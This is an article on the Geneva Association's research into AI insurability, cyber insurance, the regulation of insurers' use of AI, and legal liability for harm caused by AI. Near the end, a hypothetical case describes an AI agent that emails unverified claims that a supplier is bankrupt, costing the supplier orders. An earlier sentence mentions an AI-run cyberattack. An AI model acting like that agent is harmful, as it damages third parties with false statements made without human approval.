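# The Geneva Association on AI liability, regulation and insurability

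## The Geneva Association and how insurers decide whether a risk can be insured

The Geneva Association, formally the International Association for the Study of Insurance Economics, is an insurance industry research organisation based in Zurich. Its members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). It has 90 members, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It publishes research reports and an academic journal, and holds conferences where insurers meet regulators and scholars. Its work on artificial intelligence covers how regulators should treat insurers' own use of AI, who is liable when AI causes harm, and whether private insurers can cover the losses.

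A group of chief executives from large European insurers and reinsurers founded the Association on 27 February 1973. According to Walter Kielholz, a former chief executive of Swiss Re and later president of the Association, they were worried because inflation was driving up claims and causing losses in motor insurance, the state already owned much of the industry in France and Italy, and there were calls for more nationalisation (Kielholz 2021, *Connecting the world’s risk and insurance communities*). The founders also felt that politicians and academics knew little about private insurance. Raymond Barre, later Prime Minister of France, became the first president, and Orio Giarini ran the organisation as secretary general. The Association still wants to improve the standing of private insurance, and its mission includes highlighting the positive contributions of insurance to economies and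 societies.

The members' companies have their headquarters in 26 countries and manage $21 trillion in assets. Members meet once a year in a General Assembly and elect the board. In April 2026 the board had fifteen people, including the heads of Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re, Generali and MetLife. The Geneva Association (2026) announced that the board appointed Lard Friese, chief executive of Aegon, as chair on 3 June 2026. He succeeded Lee Yuan Siong of the Asian insurer AIA, who stays on the board. A day later the members elected Christoph Jurecka of Munich Re and Tim Sweeney of Liberty Mutual to the board.

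Members also take part in the research. The Association's main report on insuring AI, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), by Jia, Eling and Wang, came out of a working group on digital technologies. Its sponsor was Bianca Tetteroo, who heads the insurer Achmea and sits on the Association's board. Ruo (Alex) Jia works for the Association and teaches at Peking University. Eling and Wang are professors at St. Gallen and Colorado State, respectively. People from AXA, Tokio Marine, Ping An and other insurers gave interviews or contributed text.

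This arrangement gives the Association's researchers access that outsiders seldom have to underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept and at what price. It also means that the companies that would sell AI insurance, or refuse to, guide the research and supply part of the evidence. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), for instance, includes a table of cases in which insurers improved their clients' security, all provided by an employee of the cyber insurer Resilience. The Association is not a lobby, however. Some wanted to turn it into one after the 2008 financial crisis, and Kielholz lists why that failed: it had too little money and staff, it had no natural counterpart among global regulators, its members came mostly from large insurers, and lobbying threatened its credibility as a source of sound analysis. Its reports are most informative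 about what insurers do and fear, and need more checking where they recommend that others, such as the state or the software industry, bear a cost.

The Association's journal, *The Geneva Papers on Risk and Insurance*, has appeared since 1976. Giarini wanted it to give insurance questions a firm place in universities. It publishes research by academics from many institutions, who are responsible for their own conclusions, so its articles do not state the Association's position. Some people work on both, including Jia, who co-edited the January 2025 issue on insurance technology.

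### Liability and the nine tests of insurability

Business insurance covers two kinds of loss. First-party losses are the insured firm's own, such as sales lost during a computer failure. Third-party losses are other people's losses that the law requires the firm to pay for. Under fault-based liability, a firm must pay only if the victim shows that someone was careless, while under strict liability it must pay for the harm it causes even if no one was careless. Product liability is a producer's duty to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product.

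A risk is insurable if private insurers can cover it at a price buyers will pay and without endangering their own solvency. In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for judging this, and Jia and colleagues apply them to generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or sound. Five of the criteria are actuarial, meaning they concern the losses themselves.

Losses should be random, like a fire started by lightning rather than by the owner. The maximum possible loss must be an amount the insurer can pay. The average loss should be moderate and possible to estimate. Losses should also be frequent enough for insurers to build up experience. A motor insurer sees thousands of collisions a year and can use them to price the next year's cover, whereas an insurer of nuclear plants has very few accidents to learn from.

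The fifth actuarial criterion is that information asymmetry, the gap between what the customer and the insurer know about the risk, should be small. This gap leads to adverse selection, where the customers most likely to suffer a loss tend to buy the most insurance, which raises the price for everyone and drives safer customers away. It also leads to moral hazard, where insured customers tend to take less care because someone else bears the loss. Insurers respond with questionnaires and inspections, and by making the customer pay the first part of any loss.

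Two criteria concern the market. Premiums must be high enough to pay for claims, running costs and a return to the insurer's investors, yet low enough for customers to afford. Coverage limits, the most that a policy will pay, must be acceptable to both sides, because a limit that is safe for the insurer may be too low to make the policy worth buying.

The last two criteria are societal. Cover should be consistent with public policy, which rules out insurance that reimburses criminals for their fines. It must also be legal, and the law must be settled enough for an insurer to know what it is promising to pay.

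Berliner's criteria form a checklist with no formula for combining the results. Jia and colleagues grade each criterion on a three-step scale, from minimal challenge to outright violation, and concede that the grading is subjective. A risk that scores poorly may still become insurable as knowledge and incentives change. Pain (2023) points out in *Cyber Risk Accumulation* that the first marine insurers sold policies without full actuarial calculations.

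### How losses accumulate

Accumulation risk is the danger that one event causes losses for many policyholders at once. It affects several of the insurability criteria, and insurers fear it more than large losses in themselves.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, independently of the others. The expected number of losses is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, or $10 million. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about three. Most years will bring between seven and thirteen losses, and a year with more than twenty should occur less than once in 500 years, so an insurer with $20 million available is fairly safe.

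Now suppose that all 1,000 firms rely on one computer system, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation rises from about $3 million to about $100 million.

Selling more policies reduces the insurer's risk when firms' losses are independent. With 100,000 firms, the spread shrinks from about 31% of the expected loss to about 3%. If the firms share a system, selling more policies increases the risk, and with 100,000 firms the worst case grows to $100 billion. Sharing a system also raises the price. A firm's expected loss is $10,000 a year in both cases, but an insurer covering 1,000 firms on the shared system needs about $1 billion in reserve. If investors want 8% a year on that money, each firm's premium rises by roughly $80,000.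 Few firms would pay $90,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A large insurer can lower the charge by using the same reserve to back other kinds of business, but only if those other risks don't cause losses at the same time.

### Cyber insurance as the precedent

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from attacks on computer systems and from their failure, is the nearest thing to a real test of these ideas. The Geneva Association's *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover for Gen AI* (2025) compares AI risks to cyber risks because both are hard to verify and could cause large losses. Cyber policies appeared in the mid-to-late 1990s and at first covered only liability claims. By 2018, the Association was studying their accumulation risk. Insurance Journal (2018) reported its view that a sustainable market needed protection at the source of the risk,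 an acceptable return on capital, and the ability to absorb extreme events.

In November 2023 Pain, the Association's director for cyber, described the obstacles to insuring cyber risks. Insurers have few past losses to learn from, and those may be a poor guide because attackers, unlike storms, adapt to each new defence. The technology also changes. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported the first documented cyberattack that ran largely without human intervention. How closely losses are linked also varies widely. A broken hard disk harms one firm, while a self-spreading worm can damage thousands, so the randomness criterion holds for some cyber losses and fails for others.

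Another difficulty is silent cover, which is cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused economic losses of more than $10 billion, of which insurers covered around $3 billion. Most of that sum was silent cover under ordinary property and casualty policies, and the insurers had charged nothing for it. They have since rewritten many contracts to include or exclude cyber losses expressly, but Pain found the new wordings inconsistent, with some referring to "cyber events" and others only to malicious incidents.

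Because they have so little history to draw on, insurers use simulations. Three specialist firms estimated how much a worldwide cyber event would cost the cyber insurance market. A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year.

| Modelling firm | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24 billion | $33 billion |
| Guidewire-Cyence | $10 billion | $26 billion |
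| Moody's RMS | $6 billion | $16 billion |

Even the highest figure is below the $50–65 billion that Hurricane Ian cost insurers in 2022, so the industry might be able to cope. But the figures leave out some claims under non-cyber policies, and at the 1-in-50 level the highest is four times the lowest. Simon Heather of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, who contributed to Pain's report, says the models have moved closer together over the years partly because their makers adjusted them to match insurers' views. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

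There is better data on information asymmetry. Pain and Romanosky include a summary by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who studied cyber insurance contracts that a large American broker arranged between 2019 and 2022. Firms with higher cyber risk were more likely to buy insurance. Insurers relied mainly on applicants' questionnaire answers, although outside scans of a firm's systems may predict claims better, and the scan scores made no meaningful difference to the premium. Insurers limited their exposure by capping cover, especially for large firms. This pattern fits adverse selection. Ning found no sign of moral hazard, since firms did not become riskier after buying insurance. The evidence comes from one broker, and the detailed regressions cover only 2021 and 2022, when the market was in upheaval after a wave of ransomware claims.

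As a result, Pain reported, citing a broker's figures, many insurers would offer no more than $5 million on a single policy. Companies that want more cover have to stack policies from several insurers. Each policy above the first pays only after the one below it is used up.

Insurers also protect themselves with exclusions, policy wording that removes a named risk from cover. The oldest is the war exclusion, which fits cyberattacks badly. *Insuring Hostile Cyber Activity* (2022), by Carter, Pain and Enoizi, is the last of three reports on malicious incidents that go beyond cyber terrorism but fall short of cyber war. The Association produced the series with an international forum of terrorism insurance pools. Asia Insurance Review notes that traditional war exclusions do not deal adequately with cases where a government is suspected of ordering an attack or merely shelters the hackers. Newer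 clauses often exclude attacks carried out on behalf of a state, specify the evidence needed to attribute them, and apply only if the attack seriously impairs a country's security or ability to function.

Pain defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer that takes on too much risk cannot keep its promises to anyone. That is true, but an exclusion meets the test of maximum possible loss by leaving the customer to bear the worst losses. Pain and Romanosky acknowledge that if exclusions are too broad or the wording is unclear, buyers come to see payouts as unreliable and demand falls.

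Insurers can also pass the largest losses on to investors. In a catastrophe bond, investors put up money, earn a return on it, and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. Bonds appeal to insurers because the bond markets are so large, at almost $130 trillion in 2022, while the world's insurers have about $2 trillion of capital. The insurer Beazley raised $81.5 million through the first cyber bonds in 2023, and at least five insurers or reinsurers had issued cyber securities by the time the Association returned to the subject in December 2024. Pain still described that market as "in development" and not "on the verge of lift-off", Global Reinsurance reported. Investors want quick settlement and securities they can resell, but cyber claims can end in long disputes. Investors also have to rely on the same unreliable models as insurers.

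The most contested proposal is a public backstop, under which the government pays insured losses above an agreed threshold. Britain has such an arrangement for terrorism. When the US Treasury asked for views on a cyber version in late 2022, many respondents were unconvinced, including some insurers. They feared that it would make firms careless and weaken insurers' reasons to demand good security. Hostile states might also aim for larger damage, knowing that a government would pay. Pain calls these objections legitimate but argues that a well-designed backstop can meet them, with premiums for the guarantee and a way to recover public money afterwards. His main argument is that taxpayers would probably pay for much of the damage from a catastrophe anyway, so it is better to agree on terms beforehand.

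Jaguar Land Rover's experience in 2025 offers some support for that. A cyberattack cost the carmaker about £50 million a week in lost production, and it needed a government-backed loan of £1.5 billion. But this was only one company, and a loan has to be repaid, unlike a payout. A backstop would also cap the losses of the Association's own members. Whether that amounts to a subsidy depends on the price of the guarantee, which is hard to set while the models' estimates differ so widely.

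In his 2023 report, Pain also recommends stricter liability for makers of hardware and software, so that those who could prevent security flaws pay for them. The drawbacks he lists are slower innovation, compliance costs that favour large firms, and the difficulty of deciding whom to hold responsible for flaws in open-source code that many people wrote.

The cyber insurance market has grown even though none of these questions has been settled. Premiums rose from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to around $16 billion in 2025, which is still only about 1% of property and casualty insurance. Much of the rise came from higher prices. Between 2014 and 2022 premiums grew by 27% a year, but by only 7% after adjusting for rate changes. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by 7% a year, or 15% after adjustment, because insurers were covering more risk at falling prices. In North America and Europe, 60–70% of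 companies with revenue above $1 billion buy cyber insurance, compared with 5–10% of those below $10 million.

Cyber insurance seems to work for everyday incidents. Pain and Romanosky report that average payouts to small and medium-sized firms in the United States, Canada and Britain cover close to 70% of what an incident costs them. Uncertainty about extreme events still limits what insurers will cover, and Pain and Romanosky conclude that some cyber risks are uninsurable. Their main priorities are clearer policies, better data from technology vendors and common security standards, but not the public backstop that Pain advocated in 2023.

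## How the Association thinks insurers' own use of AI should be regulated

Insurers use AI to answer customers' questions, read documents, detect fraud, handle claims and set prices. The Association has published two main reports on how to control these uses. Both rely mostly on insurers' own policies and existing insurance law.

The first report, *Promoting Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Keller, 2020), appeared in January 2020. Governments, companies and universities were rapidly issuing ethics guidelines for AI at the time, more than 80 by one count. The report compared eight of them, from the European Commission's expert group on AI, the OECD, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the World Economic Forum, IBM, Microsoft, the engineers' association IEEE and the Institute for Ethical Machine Learning. They ranged in length from 51 words (Microsoft) to more than 260 pages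 (IEEE).

Keller takes his five principles from a wider review by researchers at ETH Zurich, who found guidelines around the world converging on transparency and explainability, fairness, safety, accountability, and privacy. He concentrates on the first two because they raise problems specific to insurance. He also notes that the people who write such guidelines, apart from the Commission's expert group, generally don't acknowledge that the principles can conflict in practice.

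### Explaining a price

Several of the guidelines call for companies to be transparent before any decision is made, by telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot or that AI plays a part in a decision about them. After the decision, customers should get an explanation that helps them understand it, contest it if it is wrong, and see what they could change to get a better result. Keller gives the example of a homeowner who learns that the insurer would have offered cover if the house had storm shutters.

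Such explanations are easy to give with the generalised linear models that insurers have traditionally used for pricing. These models give each factor, such as a driver's age, its own weight, so an actuary can see what it contributes to the premium. Machine-learning models also pick up complicated interactions between factors, which makes them more accurate but harder to interpret. Keller describes a motor insurer that applied machine learning to the usual data on cars, ages and past claims, and predicted claims considerably better than with its older models.

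Methods for making a complex model easier to understand have drawbacks. An insurer can build a simpler model that imitates the complex one, but the imitation is only approximate. It can also constrain the complex model, for instance so that predicted risk can only rise with age, but this loses some accuracy. Explanations like the one about storm shutters are not always reliable when the model is complex. Keller suggests an independent audit as a last resort, though this would give customers an assurance without explaining the decision. He doesn't say how much accuracy an insurer should give up, but he favours interpretable models where the outcome matters a lot to customers, and doubts that the gains from overly complex models always justify the loss of clarity.

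### Fair prices

Fairness is harder because insurers normally treat people differently according to their risk. Keller distinguishes three ideas of a fair price. Actuarial fairness means premiums match risk, so people with similar risks pay similar premiums. Non-discrimination means premiums don't depend on irrelevant factors that people can't influence, especially membership of a legally protected group. Solidarity means people share the cost so that those at high risk can still afford cover.

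An invented example shows how the first two conflict. Suppose an insurer with no running costs or profit covers two equally large groups of drivers, A and B, whose yearly claims average $500 and $700 per driver. Actuarial fairness requires premiums of $500 for group A and $700 for group B. If A and B are ethnic groups, non-discrimination calls for a common premium, which must be $600 for the insurer to break even. Each driver in group A then pays $100 more than their expected claims, and each driver in group B pays $100 less. No set of prices can meet both standards if the groups' average claims differ.

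An insurer is also unlikely to keep a common price for long unless its rivals have to do the same. If a rival offers group A cover for $550, people in that group save $50 by switching. The first insurer keeps group B and loses $100 on each customer, a problem known as adverse selection.

Now suppose the law bans the use of ethnicity and the insurer deletes it from its data. The insurer still knows which brand of phone each customer uses. The brand has no effect on accidents in this example, but 80% of group A and 20% of group B use brand X. Four out of five brand X users therefore belong to group A, and their average claims are 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $700 = $540. For everyone else the average is $660. A model trained on past claims will therefore set premiums of $540 and $660, although it has no data on ethnicity.

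Group A's members now pay $564 on average and group B's pay $636, so the phone alone restores $72 of the original $200 gap. A second, independent clue that separates the groups equally well raises the gap to about $106. With enough clues, the premiums approach $500 and $700 again.

Keller warns that removing a sensitive attribute is often not enough to prevent discrimination, because other data can stand in for the attribute. Discrimination is also difficult to measure. He cites a list of 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that no system can satisfy all of them at once. He concludes that insurers cannot avoid discriminating and must choose how to do it. Laws restrict that choice and vary by country. EU law prohibits unequal treatment by gender, while insurers in the United States may often use gender in pricing. Some regulators limit the ratio between the highest and lowest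 premiums, which protects solidarity but reduces actuarial fairness.

Keller's three recommendations are all for insurers, who should write internal guidelines for AI, make particular people or committees responsible for it, and train their staff and agents. He wants them to take the most care with decisions that affect customers most. Software that extracts text from a medical bill needs little oversight, whereas a pricing model that uses new data about people's lifestyles needs a great deal. One insurer he describes runs nine tests on the output of its pricing system. The Dutch insurers' association tracks how much premiums vary and whether individuals can still get cover.

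These measures are sensible but voluntary. Keller also lets insurers choose a suitable definition of fairness for each use of AI, and there are so many definitions that an insurer could pick one its prices already satisfy. Outsiders would need access to the prices and the customer data to check whether it had done so.

### The case for insurance-specific rules

Dennis Noordhoek, the Association's director for public policy and regulation, wrote the second report, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, for regulators and policymakers. He compared different jurisdictions' approaches and found that regulators can manage the risks of AI in insurance with existing technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tools an insurer uses, and that general AI laws covering every industry could hinder innovation (Geneva Association, 2023).

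Noordhoek's main argument is that the risks "are not new". AI may heighten threats to privacy and the risk of discrimination, but insurance regulators have long dealt with both. He recommends that they build on their existing rules and tailor them to AI. He also wants more coherent rules across countries, since many insurers operate in several. Jad Ariss, the Association's managing director, added that data rules should be balanced and focus on outcomes for customers.

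Much of this is right. A premium that breaks discrimination law is illegal whether an actuary or a model calculated it, and insurance supervisors know the business better than a general AI regulator would. But existing rules can fail to control even old risks. Many fairness rules restrict the information that insurers may use, and the insurer in the example above obeys such a rule and still charges the two groups different prices. Keller had already pointed out that even a small systematic error can do widespread harm once an automated system makes decisions at scale.

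### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU chose a general law, the AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not list insurance as high-risk, but legislators later added life and health insurance because of concerns about fairness, discrimination and privacy. Noordhoek recounts this in a contribution to *Gen AI in the Insurance Customer Journey* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) and says the high-risk rules also cover claims handling. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2025), lists only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

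Noordhoek thinks the Act has benefits for consumers. Insurers will have to tell customers when AI is involved in life and health insurance decisions, use representative training data, check for bias and keep humans in charge. Customers will be able to challenge the results. But he fears that the cost of complying will discourage insurers from developing useful tools, including ones that help prevent losses.

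His evidence for that is thin. He cites an estimate that compliance could take up to 17% of AI budgets, but it dates from July 2021, when the proposal did not yet classify insurance as high-risk. He also worries that limits on real-time biometric identification could make digital services less convenient for customers, but the Act's ban concerns police use in public places, so it should matter little to insurers.

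The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so nobody can measure what they cost insurers. The EU Council approved changes to the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The start date for the category that includes life and health insurance was delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The duties, such as risk management and human oversight, stay the same. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026.

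The duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, as legislators did not delay it. An insurer's chatbot must therefore already be identifiable as one, whatever kind of insurance the customer asks about.

For the remaining uses of AI, such as pricing motor insurance or detecting fraud, the EU has done roughly what Noordhoek recommended. In August 2025 EIOPA published an opinion that explains to national supervisors how existing insurance laws apply to AI. The main ones are Solvency II, which governs insurers' capital and management, and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how they sell insurance. The opinion creates no new requirements and does not cover systems that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. It covers data governance, record-keeping, fairness, cybersecurity, explainability and human oversight, and EIOPA expects stronger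 measures where the risk is greater.

The European actuaries' association, AAE (2025), welcomed this approach and recommended actuaries as well qualified to help with it. However, Insurance Europe, a trade body separate from the Geneva Association, replied to the draft by doubting EIOPA's assurance that the opinion would not extend the AI Act's requirements to every use of AI. It pointed to a paragraph on record-keeping that referred insurers to an example meant for high-risk systems.

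The opinion gives Noordhoek's view some support, since EIOPA agrees that existing law already applies to AI. But EIOPA also thought supervisors needed guidance on what that law requires, and its guidance covers many of the same topics as the AI Act. Under the opinion, supervisors can adjust their expectations to each system, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to every life or health insurer that uses AI to assess risks or set prices.

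### US state regulators

In the United States, the states supervise insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had put it into effect by 2025. In it, the commissioners remind insurers that existing laws against unfair discrimination cover decisions made with AI, and say they expect every insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems. This is close to what Keller and Noordhoek recommend. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, objected that the bulletin focused too much on insurers' internal procedures, and wanted it to require tests of the results for consumers.

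Some states have moved in that direction. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. The state's regulator wrote governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to motor and health insurers in 2025. In July 2024, New York's financial regulator told insurers to test whether their data and models disproportionately disadvantage protected groups and, if they do, to look for a less discriminatory method.

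Tests like these could catch the phone-brand problem because they examine prices as well as inputs. But they require someone to know or estimate which group each customer belongs to, and insurers often don't collect that information. In 2023 Colorado's regulator proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. Having insurers infer a trait they aren't allowed to use is an uncomfortable way to protect people from discrimination, but it is hard to see how else they could measure the effect.

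Colorado and New York have insurance-specific rules that require more of insurers on discrimination than the model bulletin does. Noordhoek's argument for leaving AI to insurance regulators is therefore not an argument for lighter rules, although the Association tends to conflate the two in its warnings about innovation.

### What customers want

In February 2025 the Association also surveyed 6,000 insurance customers online, 1,000 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 19-question survey was limited to people aged 21 to 70 who had bought or renewed insurance within the past three years and who passed a test question on what generative AI is. It is separate from the Association's survey of 600 businesses about insuring AI risks.

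Jia and colleagues report that 45% of respondents had noticed their insurer using chatbots or virtual assistants and 32% had noticed automatically generated or personalised documents, while 18% were not sure whether their insurer used AI in dealing with them. The EU's disclosure duty should reduce that uncertainty among European customers.

Half of the respondents found that generative AI tools made dealing with their insurer much easier, and another 36% found them somewhat helpful. When asked about insurers using AI to interact with them, 37% liked it, 12% were uncomfortable, and 47% accepted it if the service was at least as good as a person would provide. Jia and colleagues call this last group neutral and report that over 80% are favourable or neutral. That grouping is too generous, because the 47% set a condition that their insurer might not meet.

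The most common worry was the lack of a human touch, which nearly 40% mentioned. The share was above 40% in France, Britain and the United States, and below 30% in China and Japan. When respondents rated the features of insurers' AI tools, though, data security and accuracy came first, with access to a human just behind. More people wanted additional AI help than wanted less in every service except targeted advertising. Demand was strongest for comparing quotes and policy terms.

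Customers also use AI on their own. In the survey, 68% had used tools such as ChatGPT while buying insurance, and 46% had used them to compare products. These figures probably overstate use among insurance customers in general. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the test question may have skewed the sample towards people who know and like the technology, and an online survey is likely to do the same.

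The survey is less useful as a guide to regulating prices. Bias and discrimination ranked last among the six specific worries respondents could choose, but customers see only their own premiums and can't tell whether a model treats their group worse. The sample also left out anyone who had not recently bought insurance, including people insurers had refused or priced out.

*Consumers want AI speed and a human agent* (Recamara, 2026) reports on a newer American survey that also found demand for human contact. Only 6% of consumers would rely on AI alone after an accident or for a major claim. The survey was by the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, whose members would lose business if customers were happy without them. Jia and colleagues, whose sponsors have more to gain from automation, nevertheless advise insurers to keep people involved in complex and emotional cases, and consider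 fully autonomous AI agents premature. They cite the American insurer Allstate, which uses OpenAI's models to draft nearly all of its 50,000 claims emails a day and has employees review them before they go out.

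## Who is liable when AI causes harm

An insurer whose AI treats customers unfairly has to answer to its regulator. Any company whose AI injures people or costs them money may also face lawsuits, and it is often unclear which company a victim should sue. One firm may have developed the model, another built it into a product, and a third used that product to serve the victim. Insurers can't price liability cover without some idea of who will be legally liable.

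The Geneva Association has described this problem in several publications since 2023, but none recommends which of these firms should pay. It has been bolder on cyber risk, where Pain called for stricter liability for makers of hardware and software.

### What liability insurers expected

In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Pain (2023) reported on a survey of the Association's members about the liability claims companies might face over the next five to ten years. The online survey ran from late March to June 2022. It drew 54 responses from liability experts at 24 insurers and reinsurers, which together probably account for a quarter of the world's property and casualty insurance. Half of the respondents worked in underwriting, 39% in risk management, and only 11% in legal or claims departments.

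More than three-quarters of respondents thought AI would significantly influence future liability. They tended to worry most about technologies that many industries already used, and less about rarer ones such as nanotechnology. But when they ranked five broad causes of liability, nearly 40% put litigation practices first. Their concerns included sympathetic juries, aggressive claimants' lawyers, and investors who finance lawsuits in return for a share of the award.

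The survey measured how much AI worried insurers, not who should pay for the harm, and it closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pain thinks responsibility for AI's mistakes might shift from the user to the software's producer. But he notes that legal theories still tend to rely on identifying a human developer behind the software, and may not suit a system that keeps changing as it collects data. He adds that many companies already misjudge their liability in cloud computing, assuming they have passed on the risk once another firm stores their data. In most cases, they remain legally responsible for the data.

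Liability claims can also take years or decades to develop. Most general liability policies cover harm that happens while the policy is in force, however late the claim arrives. An insurer that sells such a policy in 2026 may therefore have to pay under legal standards that courts don't settle until the 2030s. Professional liability policies mainly cover claims made during the policy period, so their insurers can adjust sooner.

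After the survey, the Association set up a group of members' liability experts to follow these trends. The Geneva Association's *Evolving Liability Monitoring Group* (2024) summarises the group's first meeting, in May 2024, where the experts discussed generative AI with Avi Gesser, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. They thought existing law could handle some of the consequences, so AI might not create intractable problems for ordinary liability insurance. However, they expected AI's new features to lead "almost inevitably" to changes in liability standards and legal procedures. They also acknowledged that insurers' emerging-risk teams seldom isolate the liability implications at first, because the issues are so complex.

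The Association is less neutral about litigation in general. The programme of its *Evolving Liability Conference 2025* (2025) included a session on how insurers could halt the trend in favour of claimants, focusing on practical ways to promote legal reform. In the 2022 survey, only 35% of respondents thought lobbying for such reforms would be effective.

### Proof, software and waivers

According to the Association's 2025 report on generative AI, by Jia and colleagues, a claimant typically has to prove that they suffered actual harm, that the provider was negligent or broke a contract, and that the negligence or breach was the proximate cause of the harm. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to hold the provider responsible.

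A patient who receives the wrong treatment after an AI system misreads a scan can easily show harm. But proving negligence requires knowing how the developer tested the system, and proving causation requires knowing what the doctor would have done without it. The system's opacity can also hurt the defendant, because a firm will struggle to defend a decision it can't explain.

Under product liability, the patient would not have to prove negligence, but this applies only if software counts as a product. Jia and colleagues note that whether it does was unclear in the EU until recently, and that American courts are still working out what standard of care applies to software.

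Suppliers of generative AI usually include liability waivers in their terms, which leaves the liability with the business that serves the customer. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

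A waiver binds only those who agreed to it, so an injured outsider may still be able to sue the developer. But it can stop the deploying firm from recovering its losses from the developer. Suppose a firm pays its customers $2 million for an AI system's mistakes, and its contract caps the supplier's liability at the annual fee of $50,000. The firm can recover only 2.5% of its loss. An insurer that pays the firm's claim generally takes over the firm's right to recover from others, subject to any limits the firm accepted. Jia and colleagues advise both sides to allocate liability in their contract. This is good advice for a large bank, but a small firm that buys a standard AI service can rarely negotiate the terms.

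### One crash under three rules

Self-driving cars make the differences between liability rules easy to see, though the Association has published little on them. Suppose a car is driving itself when its software fails to recognise a cyclist in low sun. The cyclist's injuries cost €300,000. The owner was sitting in the driver's seat, had installed every update, and received no warning to take over.

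| Rule | What the cyclist must prove | Who pays | Which insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Someone was careless and this caused the injury | The manufacturer, if it was careless; otherwise nobody | The manufacturer's liability insurer, or else any health or accident insurer the cyclist has |
| Strict liability for the owner | The car caused the injury | The owner | The owner's motor insurer |
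| Product liability | The car or its software was defective and this caused the injury | The manufacturer, and possibly the software supplier | Their product liability insurers |

Under the fault-based rule, the cyclist can win damages only by showing that the manufacturer designed or tested the software carelessly, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Swiss Re points out that if a human had been driving, the driver would ordinarily still be liable. Germany, for example, holds a car's keeper strictly liable. The motor insurer pays the cyclist and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

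Product liability puts the cost on the company that can fix the software, but the injured person still has to show a defect, which can be difficult. A self-driving car may have fewer accidents than human drivers and still hit a cyclist whom any human would have seen. The court's decision may then depend on whether it compares the car with a careful human driver or with other self-driving cars.

Anderson, Kalra and colleagues expected American law to put more emphasis on the manufacturer's liability (*Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). The law firm Kennedys predicted a similar shift, and a fall in motor premiums of up to 60% if drivers switched to autonomous cars (Intelligent Insurer, *Autonomous cars could prompt 60% drop in insurance premium revenue*, 2019).

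The shift would also concentrate losses. Suppose the same software error causes 100 such crashes, and ten motor insurers each cover ten of the cars. If the owners are liable, each insurer pays €3 million, but if the manufacturer is liable, the whole €30 million falls on its own insurance. Making the manufacturer liable gives it the strongest reason to fix the error, but it also creates accumulation risk.

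Britain makes the motor insurer pay first when a self-driving car causes harm. Designing Buildings' *Autonomous vehicles and the insurance market* describes a 2017 bill that effectively placed strict liability on insurers, and Parliament adopted this approach in a 2018 act. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer, so two companies that can afford experts argue over the software. The insurer needs the car's data to do this. In *ABI's Bose on motor insurance reset as autonomous cars arrive*, Bose, director of general insurance at the Association of British Insurers, lists access to data among the things reshaping liability as driverless taxis come to British roads.

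### When the AI is an agent

AI agents plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. Christoph Krieg of the insurance technology firm Peak3 warns, in a contribution to the Association's 2025 report, that it may be difficult to trace what caused a harmful outcome and to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible.

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a retail company asks an AI agent to protect the business from unreliable suppliers. The agent misreads a news report and emails other retailers that a supplier is bankrupt, which costs the supplier €1 million in orders. The manager gave a vague instruction, the retailer let the agent send emails without approval, and the developer's model misread the report. The loss would not have happened without all three, and each party can blame the other two.

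Courts often divide damages among several careless parties, so the case is not hopeless for the supplier. But nobody has yet settled what precautions a careful deployer of agents should take. Jia and colleagues observe that companies currently keep a person accountable for AI's output, such as a plant manager who approves a production schedule an AI system proposed. Such approval means less if an agent takes hundreds of actions an hour. Krieg expects the insurability of agents to depend heavily on how well companies govern them.

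### The law in the European Union

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims bring fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output unless the defendant proved otherwise.

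The Commission listed this proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it thought political agreement was unlikely, according to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on AI in medicine. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

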